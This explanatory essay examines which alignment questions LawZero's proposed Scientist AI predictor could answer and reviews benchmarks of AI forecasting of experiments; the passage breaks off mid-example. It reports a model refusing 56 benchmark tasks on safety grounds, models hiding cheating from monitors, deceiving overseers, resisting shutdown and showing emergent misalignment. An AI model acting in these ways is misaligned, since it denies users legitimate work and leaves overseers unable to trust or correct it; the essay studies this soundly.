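# Which alignment questions a probabilistic AI predictor can answer: facts, proofs, concepts and values

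## What is the predictor, and what would it be asked about alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and of preventing harm when they don't. Research on it covers training methods, tests that catch bad behaviour, and the harder question of which intentions an AI system should serve.

Some researchers hope to speed this work up with AI, but an AI research assistant with goals of its own may be what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. One way around this problem is to build a *predictor*, a system that has no goals and does a single job. A user gives it a claim and some context, and it returns the probability that the claim is true. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded in June 2025, have published a design for a predictor called Scientist AI.

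### What the probability stands for

LawZero wants the probability the predictor gives to approximate a Bayesian posterior. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a *prior*, the probabilities it gives to rival hypotheses before seeing any data. Each observation shifts probability toward the hypotheses that made it likely. The resulting probabilities are the *posterior*.

Suppose a laboratory worries that a new model hides some of its abilities during safety tests. Going by earlier models, the laboratory starts at 10%. It runs a test that raises a flag on 80% of models that hide abilities and on 20% of models that don't, and the flag goes up. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would hide abilities and 80 of those would trigger the flag; 900 would hide nothing, and 180 of those would trigger it anyway. So 80 of the 260 flagged models are hiding something:

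P(hiding | flag) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

A second, independent flag would raise the figure to 64%. If the test flagged both kinds of model equally often, the figure would stay at 10% no matter how many times the laboratory ran the test.

A predictor is *calibrated* if the claims to which it gives 70% probability turn out true about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated predictor can still be uninformative. In a city where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. People can check calibration only on claims whose truth eventually becomes known.

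### From raw text to a probability

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026). They warn that developers train today's chatbots first to imitate human writing and then to win human approval, and that both steps may instil goals nobody specified. Training would reward their predictor only for closely matching the posterior given a fixed dataset, not for the consequences of releasing an answer.

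The predictor works on statements, which are sentences that are either true or false. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account of the design, gives the example that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the sample output is a probability of 0.05. "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is also a statement, because he either said it or didn't. "Hello!" by itself is not a statement because it makes no claim, and neither is "Red is the best color," because it expresses a taste.

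That trick is the basis of the first stage, which Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualization. This stage turns every item of raw text into one of two kinds of record. Proven results, direct measurements, and the outputs of programs that someone ran become factual records. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something, with the venue and date attached.

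Their example is the claim, from the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions, that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The pipeline would store the fact that the Society's page made this claim in 2025, which an astronomer can accept, rather than store the claim itself as a fact about the Earth. The Earth's upward acceleration would remain a *latent claim*, meaning a claim about the world that was not observed and whose probability the predictor has to infer from what was observed. Bengio and colleagues expect that probability to be negligible because the claim conflicts with most of the data.

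Dropping stones in one place can't distinguish gravity from a flat Earth accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s², because the stone and the floor would meet in the same way under both hypotheses. It is uninformative for the same reason as the test that flags every model equally. But a rigid flat Earth in steady acceleration would give the same reading everywhere, and instruments read about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 near the poles. Satellites are further evidence against the Society's claim. The predictor would have to find observations like these, which bear on the claim without mentioning it.

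The pipeline treats scientific publications the same way as the Society's page, recording a published theory as something that scientists said. The predictor can therefore, in principle, assign a low probability to a consensus view, and the attached metadata let it learn which sources tend to be right. Someone still has to decide what counts as measured or proven. Bengio and colleagues leave the pipeline's designers some discretion to treat scientific statements as factual, and LawZero classifies "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as factual. The paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm, and how software would make that distinction across a very large body of text is an open question.

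In the second stage the predictor assigns its probabilities, either in one step or with help from an *Explainer*, a trained model that proposes a few latent claims relevant to the query. The predictor itself gives each claim a probability, and the system averages over the possibilities. Suppose a team announces that a training method stops a model from lying, and a researcher asks whether an independent team will report the same result. The Explainer proposes the latent claim "the method stops the model from lying". If the predictor gives this claim a probability of 60%, and gives a successful replication 80% when the claim is true and 10% when it is false, the answer is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%. In practice the Explainer would propose several sets of latent claims and the system would average across them.

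Whenever a communication act asserts x, the design requires the Explainer to include "x is true" among the latent claims. Outside mathematics and formal science, nearly all the training records are communication acts. Without this rule, a predictor might become very good at forecasting what people write while almost never having to assign a probability to the claim itself. The rule forces it to do so for every assertion in the dataset. A run of failed replications would then lower the probability that the claim is true, as well as the probability that the next team reports success.

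In the final stage, deployment, software around the predictor decides whether to release the number. It compares the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released with the probability if it is withheld. If release raises the risk too much, the user gets an abstention. LawZero illustrates this with a query about producing a deadly toxin. The software might also withhold answers to some alignment questions, such as how a model could evade its monitors.

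### "Is x true?" and "What would a person say about x?"

Language models produce probabilities too, but as LawZero points out, these describe how likely one string of words is to follow another, not how likely a claim is to be true. The Scientist AI predictor should be able to handle both kinds of query and keep them apart, since otherwise it would only be imitating what people write. For example, it should assign a high probability to "The Flat Earth Society's next FAQ will claim that the Earth accelerates upward" and a probability close to zero to "The Earth accelerates upward."

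Most of the predictor's data consists of people talking, but Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect the bare claim to come to mean "this is how the world is". First, people's beliefs generally have causes in the world, so a causal model that includes the fact will explain what people say better than a model that takes their statements as given. Second, the prior favours compact explanations, so it should favour those that include facts. One fact, such as a chemical compound having a certain property, can account for measurements as well as statements by many authors in many languages, while an explanation that mentions only statements has to account for each one separately.

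This argument is quite persuasive for claims about compounds and planets. It is weaker where people mostly repeat one another, because a shared education or a passing fashion can explain their agreement about as compactly as a shared fact can. Bengio and colleagues label as assumptions that factual explanations dominate and that the predictor understands what ordinary sentences mean. They suggest testing these assumptions with paraphrases, translations, contradictory claims, and pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask if something is true or if someone said it. They also concede that they have only partly dealt with *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a system's outputs to reflect what its internal workings represent. Their accuracy claims apply in the limit of ample data and computing power.

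### What a safety researcher might ask

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the earlier statement of the programme, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) foresaw three main uses for a predictor: speeding up science, including AI safety research; checking the actions that other AI systems propose; and helping people build still more capable AI more safely, which they think is especially dangerous to leave to systems that act on their own. They also held that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs, so a predictor could help choose experiments as well as predict their results. In its announcement of the newer paper, LawZero (2026) likewise expects a tool for generating hypotheses and reasoning about probabilities, in fields from medicine to AI safety.

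Because the predictor accepts only true-or-false claims, a researcher would have to phrase each question as one. These are the sort of thing an alignment researcher might try:

- Adding documents about cheating on tests to a given model's training data will raise the rate at which it cheats by at least ten percentage points.
- A lie detector built from the internal activations of one family of models will catch at least 90% of deliberate falsehoods in another family.
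- In a formally specified debate between two AI systems before a weaker judge, an honest debater with limited computing time can always win.
- A model that behaves well only when it detects monitoring is misaligned, even if it never causes any harm.
- An AI system ought to refuse a lawful instruction from its owner when obeying would seriously injure a third party.
- Most alignment researchers who answer a survey in 2028 will say that current methods are inadequate for systems more capable than humans.

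The claims have the same grammatical form, and the predictor would assign a probability to each. A well-equipped team could check the claim about cheating by training the model twice, but it is far from clear what anyone would measure to find out whether an AI system ought to refuse the instruction. Bengio and colleagues say they do not guarantee that their system would converge on the truth about moral claims. The survey claim is easy to check once the replies are in, but the replies would show what researchers think of current methods, not whether the methods are adequate.

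### A design with money behind it

Nobody can put these questions to a Scientist AI predictor yet, and there is no known public report that one has been built or tested. The July 2026 paper contains definitions, theorems and informal arguments, but no experiments. Its central safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, if dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and training does not concentrate on them. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

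LawZero, which is building such a predictor, has secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. The money will pay for research staff and computing infrastructure in Canada, and LawZero also plans an office in Berlin. Be Giant's essay *How to keep AI in check?*, which warmly supports the project, says LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

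Those products may not be research tools. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that, when Patriquin visited the office, LawZero had roughly 40 staff and had not decided what its eventual product would be. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. Bengio has since said in a CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that LawZero has shifted its research toward shorter-term goals to have an effect sooner. A predictor that alignment researchers could consult on the questions above is presumably further off than a guardrail.

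For now, the nearest evidence is indirect and comes from ordinary language models. Bengio and colleagues say developers should not start the predictor from a pretrained language model. Their safety argument assumes a system trained only on contextualized records, whereas a pretrained model has already learned from raw text in which claims are not labeled separately from facts. They would welcome experiments that fine-tune an existing model with the Scientist AI objective, but only to compare the approaches.

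If a language model does well on a forecasting task without having seen the answers, its training text contains enough information for the forecast. A Scientist AI predictor trained on the same text should be able to use that information, since contextualization adds labels and in principle removes nothing. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or the model may be repeating popular opinion, a fault the new design is meant to correct. Even if the language model scores well, LawZero would have to train its own predictor from scratch to the same level of competence before it could offer researchers anything better.

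## Which alignment questions can data settle?

We can sort claims like the samples above by what would settle a disagreement about them: an experiment, a proof, an argument about concepts, or a judgment of value.

An *empirical question* is one that an observation or experiment would settle. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives several examples in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model not to display bad intentions in its written reasoning, to see whether it would stop cheating on its tasks. The training hid the cheating but didn't remove it. Other researchers can check either result by repeating the training.

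A *formal question* needs a proof or a computation. Bengio and colleagues wanted to know whether the posterior itself could favour some futures over others because of what releasing its predictions would bring about. Imagine relabeling the possible futures, for instance by swapping heads and tails on every future coin toss, in a way that changes neither the past nor any prior probability. A predictor is *consequence-invariant* if it gives a claim and its relabeled counterpart the same probability. Write P for the prior, D for the data, and σ for the relabeling. Then the posterior passes in one line:

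P(σy | σx, D) = P(σx and σy and D) / P(σx and D) = P(x and y and D) / P(x and D) = P(y | x, D)

The middle step works because the data lie in the past, which σ leaves alone, and because σ preserves the prior.

Bengio and colleagues answer another formal question with their safety theorem, which limits the chance of training a dangerous predictor. The limit is C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. They prove that the limit holds but offer only informal arguments that C and R are small.

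*Conceptual questions* are about how to define, frame or argue for something, and neither experiment nor proof settles them directly. One is what counts as an agent, which Kenton and colleagues (2022) and Garrabrant and colleagues (2021) tried to define formally. Two people can agree about everything a thermostat does and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Another is whether "AI alignment" names a single goal. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that it doesn't. The paper anticipates that a critic might prefer citation counts or surveys, and replies that nobody can judge whether a survey captures the disagreement until someone has worked out what the disagreement is.

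A *normative question* asks what is good or permissible, or what someone ought to do. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, divide the alignment problem into a technical part, how to make AI systems act on an intended set of values, and a normative part, which values to choose. A narrower normative question is what an AI system should say about a moral issue on which reasonable people disagree. Schuster and Kilov, in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), consider deciding this by crowdsourcing, by training on human ratings, or by training on a written list of principles, and argue that none of these gives a controversial answer enough justification or political legitimacy.

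### Where Carlsmith draws the line

Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can take over much of alignment research, but he worries about whether people could tell good automated research from bad. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a single number that should go up or down, such as how often a model cheats. The next easiest is what he calls normal science, where people check whether an experiment was well run, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and whether the mathematics is correct. The remaining kind is *conceptual research*, where experiments and formal methods don't help much and people can only think about the work and argue.

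He draws the line there because of humanity's track record. Physicists and biologists have made clear progress and often reach consensus, while disagreements about philosophy, politics and the distant future tend to persist. He credits the success of the sciences to experimental feedback and formal methods, and observes that a field is weaker when it has less of these. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, for example, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Alignment experiments do well by this standard because researchers can inspect a model's behaviour and internals and run tests at computer speed.

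Data can't yet settle many alignment questions, including those about threat models, overall strategies and proposals that nobody can test yet, but this could change. Carlsmith notes that more capable AI systems have let researchers test once purely theoretical ideas about deceptive models. He is also unsure that conceptual research will be harder to automate than empirical research, since he already finds models helpful for thinking through philosophical questions. He worries that people may not be able to tell when the automation has failed.

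*Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) proposed an earlier, similar division of the field. It classed clearing up confused ideas as conceptual research, and experiments and the adaptation of existing machine learning as applied research. Commenters raised cases that were hard to classify. Rob Bensinger asked where to put software experiments that test ideas from outside mainstream machine learning. adamShimi suggested splitting the project, with the experiments counted as applied research and the rest as conceptual.

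Splitting projects this way makes sense because a single study can contain a result that is easy to check and a conclusion that is not. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a spectrum from crisp tasks, whose results experts can verify and agree on, to fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may differ. Researchers cannot observe before deployment whether a model will take a misaligned action afterwards, so they have to measure substitutes, such as its behaviour in staged tests or the effect of a technique on a weaker model. Drawing a conclusion about alignment from these measurements is a fuzzy judgment. People might therefore still disagree about whether a model is safe even if a predictor forecast every test score correctly.

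### The classes in the Scientist AI design

Bengio and colleagues classify claims for another reason, to specify how accurate their predictor should be on each kind. They call some statements invalid, such as "Red is the best color". A statement is *observable* if someone could in principle observe it directly, or if it follows from such observations. A statement is *deducible* from some evidence if the evidence and the prior together force its probability to 0 or 1. Anything deducible from observations also counts as observable. The remaining statements are *unobservable*, such as those about agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs, and people can generally only infer a probability for them.

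They argue that, with enough data and computation, the predictor's true-or-false judgments would come close to those of an ideal Bayesian on statements that the observed data decide. They promise less for a statement like "This model intends to deceive its overseers", which the predictor may never be able to judge true or false. But "Given this dataset, the posterior probability that the model intends to deceive its overseers is below 10%" is a mathematical claim with a definite answer, because the prior, the data and Bayes' rule fix the posterior. A good enough predictor would correctly judge whether this second claim is true, even if the posterior were 50% and so gave the overseers little information.

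Neither Carlsmith nor Bengio and colleagues classify the exact claims in this table, so the placements come from applying their definitions.

| Claim | What would settle it | Carlsmith | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on documents about cheating raises a given model's cheating rate by ten points | An experiment | Checkable | Observable |
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | A proof | Checkable | Deducible, so also observable |
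| This model intends to deceive its overseers | No single observation, though many bear on it | Largely checkable | Unobservable |
| AI systems will write most alignment papers published in 2035 | Waiting | Conceptual for now | Observable |
| A thermostat is an agent | An agreed definition | Conceptual | No class of its own |
| An AI system ought to refuse a lawful order that would seriously injure someone | A judgment of value | Conceptual | Valid but with no guarantee of accuracy, or invalid if it only expresses a preference |

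The two schemes agree on ordinary experiments and proofs. They disagree about intentions because Carlsmith asks whether experiments can keep the research in check, not whether anyone can observe the answer directly. Marks and colleagues (2025) studied whether auditors could detect hidden objectives in language models, and he counts that study as empirical. The schemes also disagree about the claim about 2035. Its answer will eventually be observable, but Carlsmith is interested in what people can check when they need to act.

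Both schemes are less helpful with values. Carlsmith mentions ethics alongside philosophy and futurism. Bengio and colleagues try to stay neutral on whether moral claims can be true or false, and would store them as communication acts either way. Putting normative questions in their own category is useful in practice because a shared definition can end an argument about whether a thermostat is an agent, but people who agree on all the definitions and facts may still disagree about what an AI system ought to do.

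### "Is it acceptable to deploy a model trained with method M?"

Most questions that matter to a laboratory mix these categories. Suppose a company has trained an AI research assistant and wants to know whether deploying it is acceptable. No experiment answers that question as stated. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how to divide it into parts. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the sketch, the training method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers. Its argument requires the model's error rate to stay below a limit during deployment, in a setting where errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

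In an invented example, the company asks the model 100,000 questions with known answers, and the model gets 70 wrong, an error rate of 0.07%. This test requires a reliable answer key and questions that resemble the ones the model will get in use. The company also needs the error rate to stay below, say, 0.1% after deployment. Whether it will is also an empirical question, but the company can check only by sampling the model's answers once people are already using them.

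If every research project relies on ten of the model's answers, and each answer has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, then the chance that a project contains a wrong answer is at most 10 × 0.1%, or 1%. This follows from a theorem called the union bound, which holds whether or not the errors are independent. Proving the theorem requires no data, but checking that each answer has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong does. A model could be wrong 0.1% of the time on average but 5% of the time on questions about its own oversight, and then the 1% limit wouldn't apply to projects on oversight.

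The definition of honesty also affects the numbers. The safety case sketch concedes that debate might not catch claims that are true but subtly misleading. If 330 of the model's correct answers were misleading and the company decided to count those as errors, the error rate would rise from 0.07% to 0.4%, even though the answers would be the same. The same calculation would then allow up to a 4% chance of a bad answer in each project. To choose between the definitions, the company needs an argument about what its researchers will rely on the answers for.

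The remaining question, the value threshold, is whether a 1% chance of a flawed project is acceptable. That depends on what a flawed project could do, who would suffer from it, and what the company gives up by waiting. Someone with the authority to accept the risk has to decide. Bengio and colleagues face the same issue because their guardrail needs a description of the harmful event it should prevent, and they call choosing that event a normative decision for humans. They also say that a description that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem, though they think an imperfect one is enough for their purposes.

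Once the company has chosen a definition and a threshold, it can ask a predictor how likely a much more tractable claim is to be true, such as "Fewer than 0.1% of this model's answers in its first six months of use will be incorrect." The sketch treats each of its claims as simply true or false, but says that a real safety case would do better to state probabilities. A good predictor could supply those probabilities, but their accuracy alone wouldn't tell the company how much risk to take.

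### Do the categories hold up?

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters after release, and found that some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Repeating either experiment would only confirm its number. The commenter thought the 1-millisecond experiments had measured how long the chemical took to leave the gap between two neurons, and had assumed it was reabsorbed when it had probably just diffused away. A scientist who only repeated measurements would conclude that biology is messy and miss this mistake.

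Carlsmith replied that his distinction depends on how people check a claim, not on what kind of thinking produced it. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in his sense because physicists could check it with predictions and mathematics. If an AI system suggested that the 1-millisecond figure measured diffusion, biologists could presumably test that too.

This preserves the classification, but the commenter's follow-up is harder to answer. People can usually check a missing assumption once someone points it out, but they can't check an assurance that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thinks this problem is about as bad in other sciences, provided the AI system isn't deliberately holding back, and he may be right, but it would still limit a predictor. A researcher could ask the predictor for the probability that a study measures what its authors think it measures,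 but nobody could check the predictor's calibration on studies whose flaws no one has yet found or ruled out.

The other objection is that even plain experimental results in alignment contain value judgments. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, a manuscript not yet peer-reviewed, Leonard Dung borrows the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's term *mixed claim* for an empirical claim with at least one variable whose definition includes a value judgment. "This training method makes models less harmful" is a mixed claim because someone has to decide what counts as harm.

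Dung's main example is a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues on training models with human feedback. They had crowdworkers judge which answers were helpful and harmless, and reported that models could learn specialized skills without becoming less aligned. But suppose users often underrate how helpful long, careful answers are because they take effort to read. On that view of helpfulness, models trained on ratings may be less aligned than they look. Even if the experimenters recorded every rating correctly, their conclusion could still depend on a contestable view of what helps people.

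One reply is to state the result as a conditional, such as "if crowdworkers' ratings are a good measure of helpfulness, then the method makes models more helpful." Dung accepts that this can work for some important assumptions, but he doubts that researchers could do it for all of them and finds that they rarely do it now. None of the abstracts of the empirical studies he discusses labels an assumption as ethical or states its conclusion as conditional on one.

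The conditional form suits a predictor well, since a user can put the assumption into the context and ask what follows. A predictor also avoids part of another problem Dung raises, called *inductive risk*. When scientists decide how much evidence to demand before they call a system aligned, they weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed danger. A predictor that gives a probability, such as 93%, leaves that weighing to whoever uses the number. But it can't undo the choices that went into its data, such as which behaviours experimenters recorded as harmful.

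Users would have to define their terms, though, which alignment researchers often fail to do. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, found that some didn't define value alignment and that the definitions in the rest varied and were often shallow. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which annotated 94 papers, reports that researchers often leave "values" undefined. In the Scientist AI design, such ambiguity is supposed to show up as uncertainty. Suppose a user asks whether method M will align a model with human values, and the predictor considers two readings equally likely. If the probability is 90% on one reading and 30% on the other, the predictor would answer 60%, which is wrong on both readings.

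### A test for a new question

Before putting a question to a predictor, a researcher can try the following:

1. Replace each loaded word ("safe", "honest", "harmful") with something people could measure. If two reasonable replacements give different answers, choose one and write down why.
2. Imagine two people who accept that wording and know the result of every relevant experiment, including those nobody has run. If they would have to agree, the question is empirical. Check whether the result will arrive before anyone has to act on it.
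3. If a proof or a finished computation would end their disagreement, the question is formal. Whether the proof's assumptions hold in the real system is usually a separate question.
4. If they would still disagree, ask each of them what would change their mind. A better definition or argument points to a conceptual question, and a different view of what matters points to a normative one.

According to the earlier claim, a model is misaligned if it behaves well only when it detects monitoring, even if it never causes harm. Two researchers could know everything such a model would do, with and without monitoring, and still disagree about whether it is misaligned. One might use the word for any model that would ignore its developers' intentions when unobserved, and the other only for models that do damage. Their disagreement is conceptual, so more test results wouldn't end it. If they agreed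 on the first definition, they could test whether a particular model meets it.

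## How well can AI systems predict the results of experiments?

Researchers can test a predictor on an empirical question about alignment by asking for a forecast, running the experiment and comparing the forecast with the result. Several teams have done this with ordinary language models. Their main worry is *leakage*, where a model has already seen the result, in its training text or through a web search, and can simply repeat it.

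### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and asked which would win on more of a set of benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair came from the same conference paper, so they had been tested under the same conditions. To keep the results from leaking to the models, the team tested on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after 1 June 2024, when the training data of their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended. The system could look up research papers, but only those published before that date.

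Without special training, GPT-4.1 picked the winner about 52% of the time, and other leading models of the day did about as badly. After the team fine-tuned it on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up papers, its accuracy rose to 77%. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 54% after the same fine-tuning, so the pairs don't seem to contain an easy shortcut that any model could learn. GPT-4.1 may already have had much of the information it needed and learned from the pairs how to use it, though it may also have learned what kind of idea tends to win in published comparisons.

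For the human comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five researchers judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the system was right on 29. Picking the best researcher on each topic after the fact raises the human score to 27. With so few pairs, the system's lead over the best researchers could easily be luck.

Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, where leakage was impossible. It got 21 right, or 64%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

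A successor, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), built a larger set of comparisons from public leaderboards. Small models fine-tuned on this set matched or beat frontier models, which again suggests that training on past outcomes improves predictions a lot.

### Why a size is harder to forecast than a winner

Predicting which of two methods will work better is usually easier than predicting the exact result of each. Suppose two training methods cut a model's cheating rate to 12% and 20%. A forecaster who expected 25% and 35% would be off by 13 and 15 points but would still pick the better method. Misjudging how often the test leads models to cheat shifts both forecasts in the same direction, so much of the error cancels in the comparison. Random guessing also picks the better method half the time but rarely comes close to the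 exact rate.

A one-point win and a thirty-point win also count the same in a comparison. Knowing which idea wins may be enough for someone deciding which to try first, but the earlier claim that documents about cheating will raise a model's cheating rate by at least ten percentage points depends on the size of the effect.

The few direct tests of numerical forecasts are discouraging. *Predictive Credit* (2026) reports a controlled study of 59 forecasts of experimental results, each giving a direction and a range that should have contained the outcome 80% of the time. The direction was right in 34 cases, and the range contained the outcome in only 33, or 56%.

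*From Data to Behavior* (2026) fed a summary of the training data into a model's internal activations to try to predict how fine-tuning on that data would change the model. In one test, the method correctly predicted that an unintended behaviour would become much more common, but it predicted a rate of 23% and the actual rate was 63%. That prediction would have been enough to warn a laboratory about the behaviour, but a laboratory with a safety limit of 30% would have gone ahead with the fine-tuning.

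### From neuroscience abstracts to unpublished laboratory work

Natural scientists have run similar tests. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, in which models and neuroscientists try to tell a recent abstract from a version with an altered result. The models were right more often than the neuroscientists, and the models' accuracy was higher when they were more confident.

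BrainBench records a model as choosing the version whose wording the model rates as more probable, which is different from rating the claim as more probable. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backward also did very well on BrainBench. A high score might require little more than familiarity with how neuroscience abstracts are usually worded, though these models may also have learned something about the brain from the backward text. Wen and colleagues consider the task easy because even a small fine-tuned model scores above 80%.

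*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 405 harder questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025, with web search turned off. Models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and experts about 20%. Accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions, lower on free-form ones, and lowest on questions that asked for a number. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

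The experts were much better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they said nobody could answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how predictable they rated the question, though they did better on questions the experts had rated as predictable. A scientist deciding whether to trust one of these models' forecasts would therefore have done better to rely on a colleague's rating of how predictable the experiment was than on the model's stated confidence.

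*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with many more resources. Each agent had up to eight hours, a graphics processor, scientific software and the web to rank a set of experiments by outcome. In one task, agents had to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product they yielded, where the versions differed only in one additive. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.

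Because the agents could search the web, there was a serious risk that they would find the published results. The team removed clues to the source of the 100 public tasks, logged every search, and told agents to stop if they found the original study. They also added 16 private tasks based on unpublished laboratory work.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on the public tasks, at 0.48, but it refused 56 of them on safety grounds, and its score is adjusted for the tasks it missed. GPT-6 Astra attempted all 100 and scored 0.43. In a typical run across all the models, the agent ranked 64% of pairs of experiments correctly. These scores probably understate how well the models would do on an average experiment. The team avoided comparisons that an agent could rank by extending a simple trend, and chose most of the tasks partly based on how difficult they were for GPT-6 Astra in pilot runs.

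On the private tasks, 12 of the 13 combinations of model and settings did significantly better than random, so the models can predict some results that they can't have read. Their accuracy depended heavily on what the laboratory had measured. All 13 combinations ranked battery electrolytes very accurately by conductivity, with scores of 0.89 to 0.95. They scored between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages the electrolytes withstand. A model's average accuracy in chemistry would have been a poor guide for a battery researcher to the accuracy of either ranking.

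GPT-6 Astra scored no better at its maximum effort setting than at its medium one, though it typically ran almost five times as long. Tu and colleagues attribute the agents' errors to poor scientific judgment. Agents often assumed that more of one ingredient would mean more of the effect, or ran elaborate simulations of quantities that didn't determine the result. Different models' rankings also agreed more with one another (average correlation 0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Agreement among several models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share a mistaken assumption.

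A system can be mediocre at forecasting and still be good at choosing experiments if it sees each result before choosing the next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI systems and human experts direct machine-learning projects while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, although the 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient. This suggests that forecasts needn't be very accurate to help researchers choose experiments, at least where experiments are quick and mistakes have minor consequences.

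### Results that surprised alignment researchers

After Betley and colleagues trained models on code with security flaws, the models encouraged users to harm themselves and said that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to predict the result without telling them that it was surprising. Owain Evans, a member of the team, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that people did not expect the result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes the survey as preregistered, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the responses showed the effect was highly unexpected.

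This is a rare case of alignment researchers recording their expectations before learning a result, but it's only one case. Evans calls it a "little survey", and people are probably more likely to mention such a survey when the result is surprising. The effect also depends on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, so a researcher who predicted no consistent effect in each model would have been right about ten of them.

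The same test would be hard to give an AI system today, since any recent model was probably trained on text about emergent misalignment. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, avoided this problem by creating new surprising results. They used an automated search to find 6,575 small training datasets that raise the rate of an unwanted behaviour, favouring datasets that looked ordinary and did not reveal their effect. One contains everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

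They showed 64 of these datasets to machine-learning researchers, who had to choose which of eight behaviours each one would cause. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time on the same datasets.

Both scores are less impressive than they look. Most of the datasets caused several of the behaviours, and the team accepted any of them as correct, so random guessing would have scored 50%. About 67% of the datasets made the model trained on them more likely to resist being shut down, so giving that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave that answer. If only the behaviour the search targeted counts as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol still beats the researchers, by 57% to 21%, and random guessing would score 12.5%.

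So there is now some evidence that an AI system can anticipate surprises of this kind better than people can. But the participants knew that every dataset had an effect and had a list of eight to choose from, whereas the researchers in the earlier survey were trying to anticipate an effect that nobody had described. In a version of the test without a list, Claude Opus 4.8 suggested four possible side effects for each dataset, and for 19% of the datasets none matched the actual behaviour.

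### Forecasting misbehaviour before training

A laboratory deciding whether to train a model on a dataset needs to know how likely the training is to cause problems. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions of this kind. Each question gives a model, a training dataset and a type of failure, such as flattering or deceiving users, and the predictor estimates the probability that the training will make that failure meaningfully more common. Chen and colleagues ran the training themselves, so nobody could look up the answers.

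One of their measures is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster makes three predictions:

- 80% that a model's cheating rate will rise, and it does: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- 30% that a lie detector will work on a second model, and it doesn't: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
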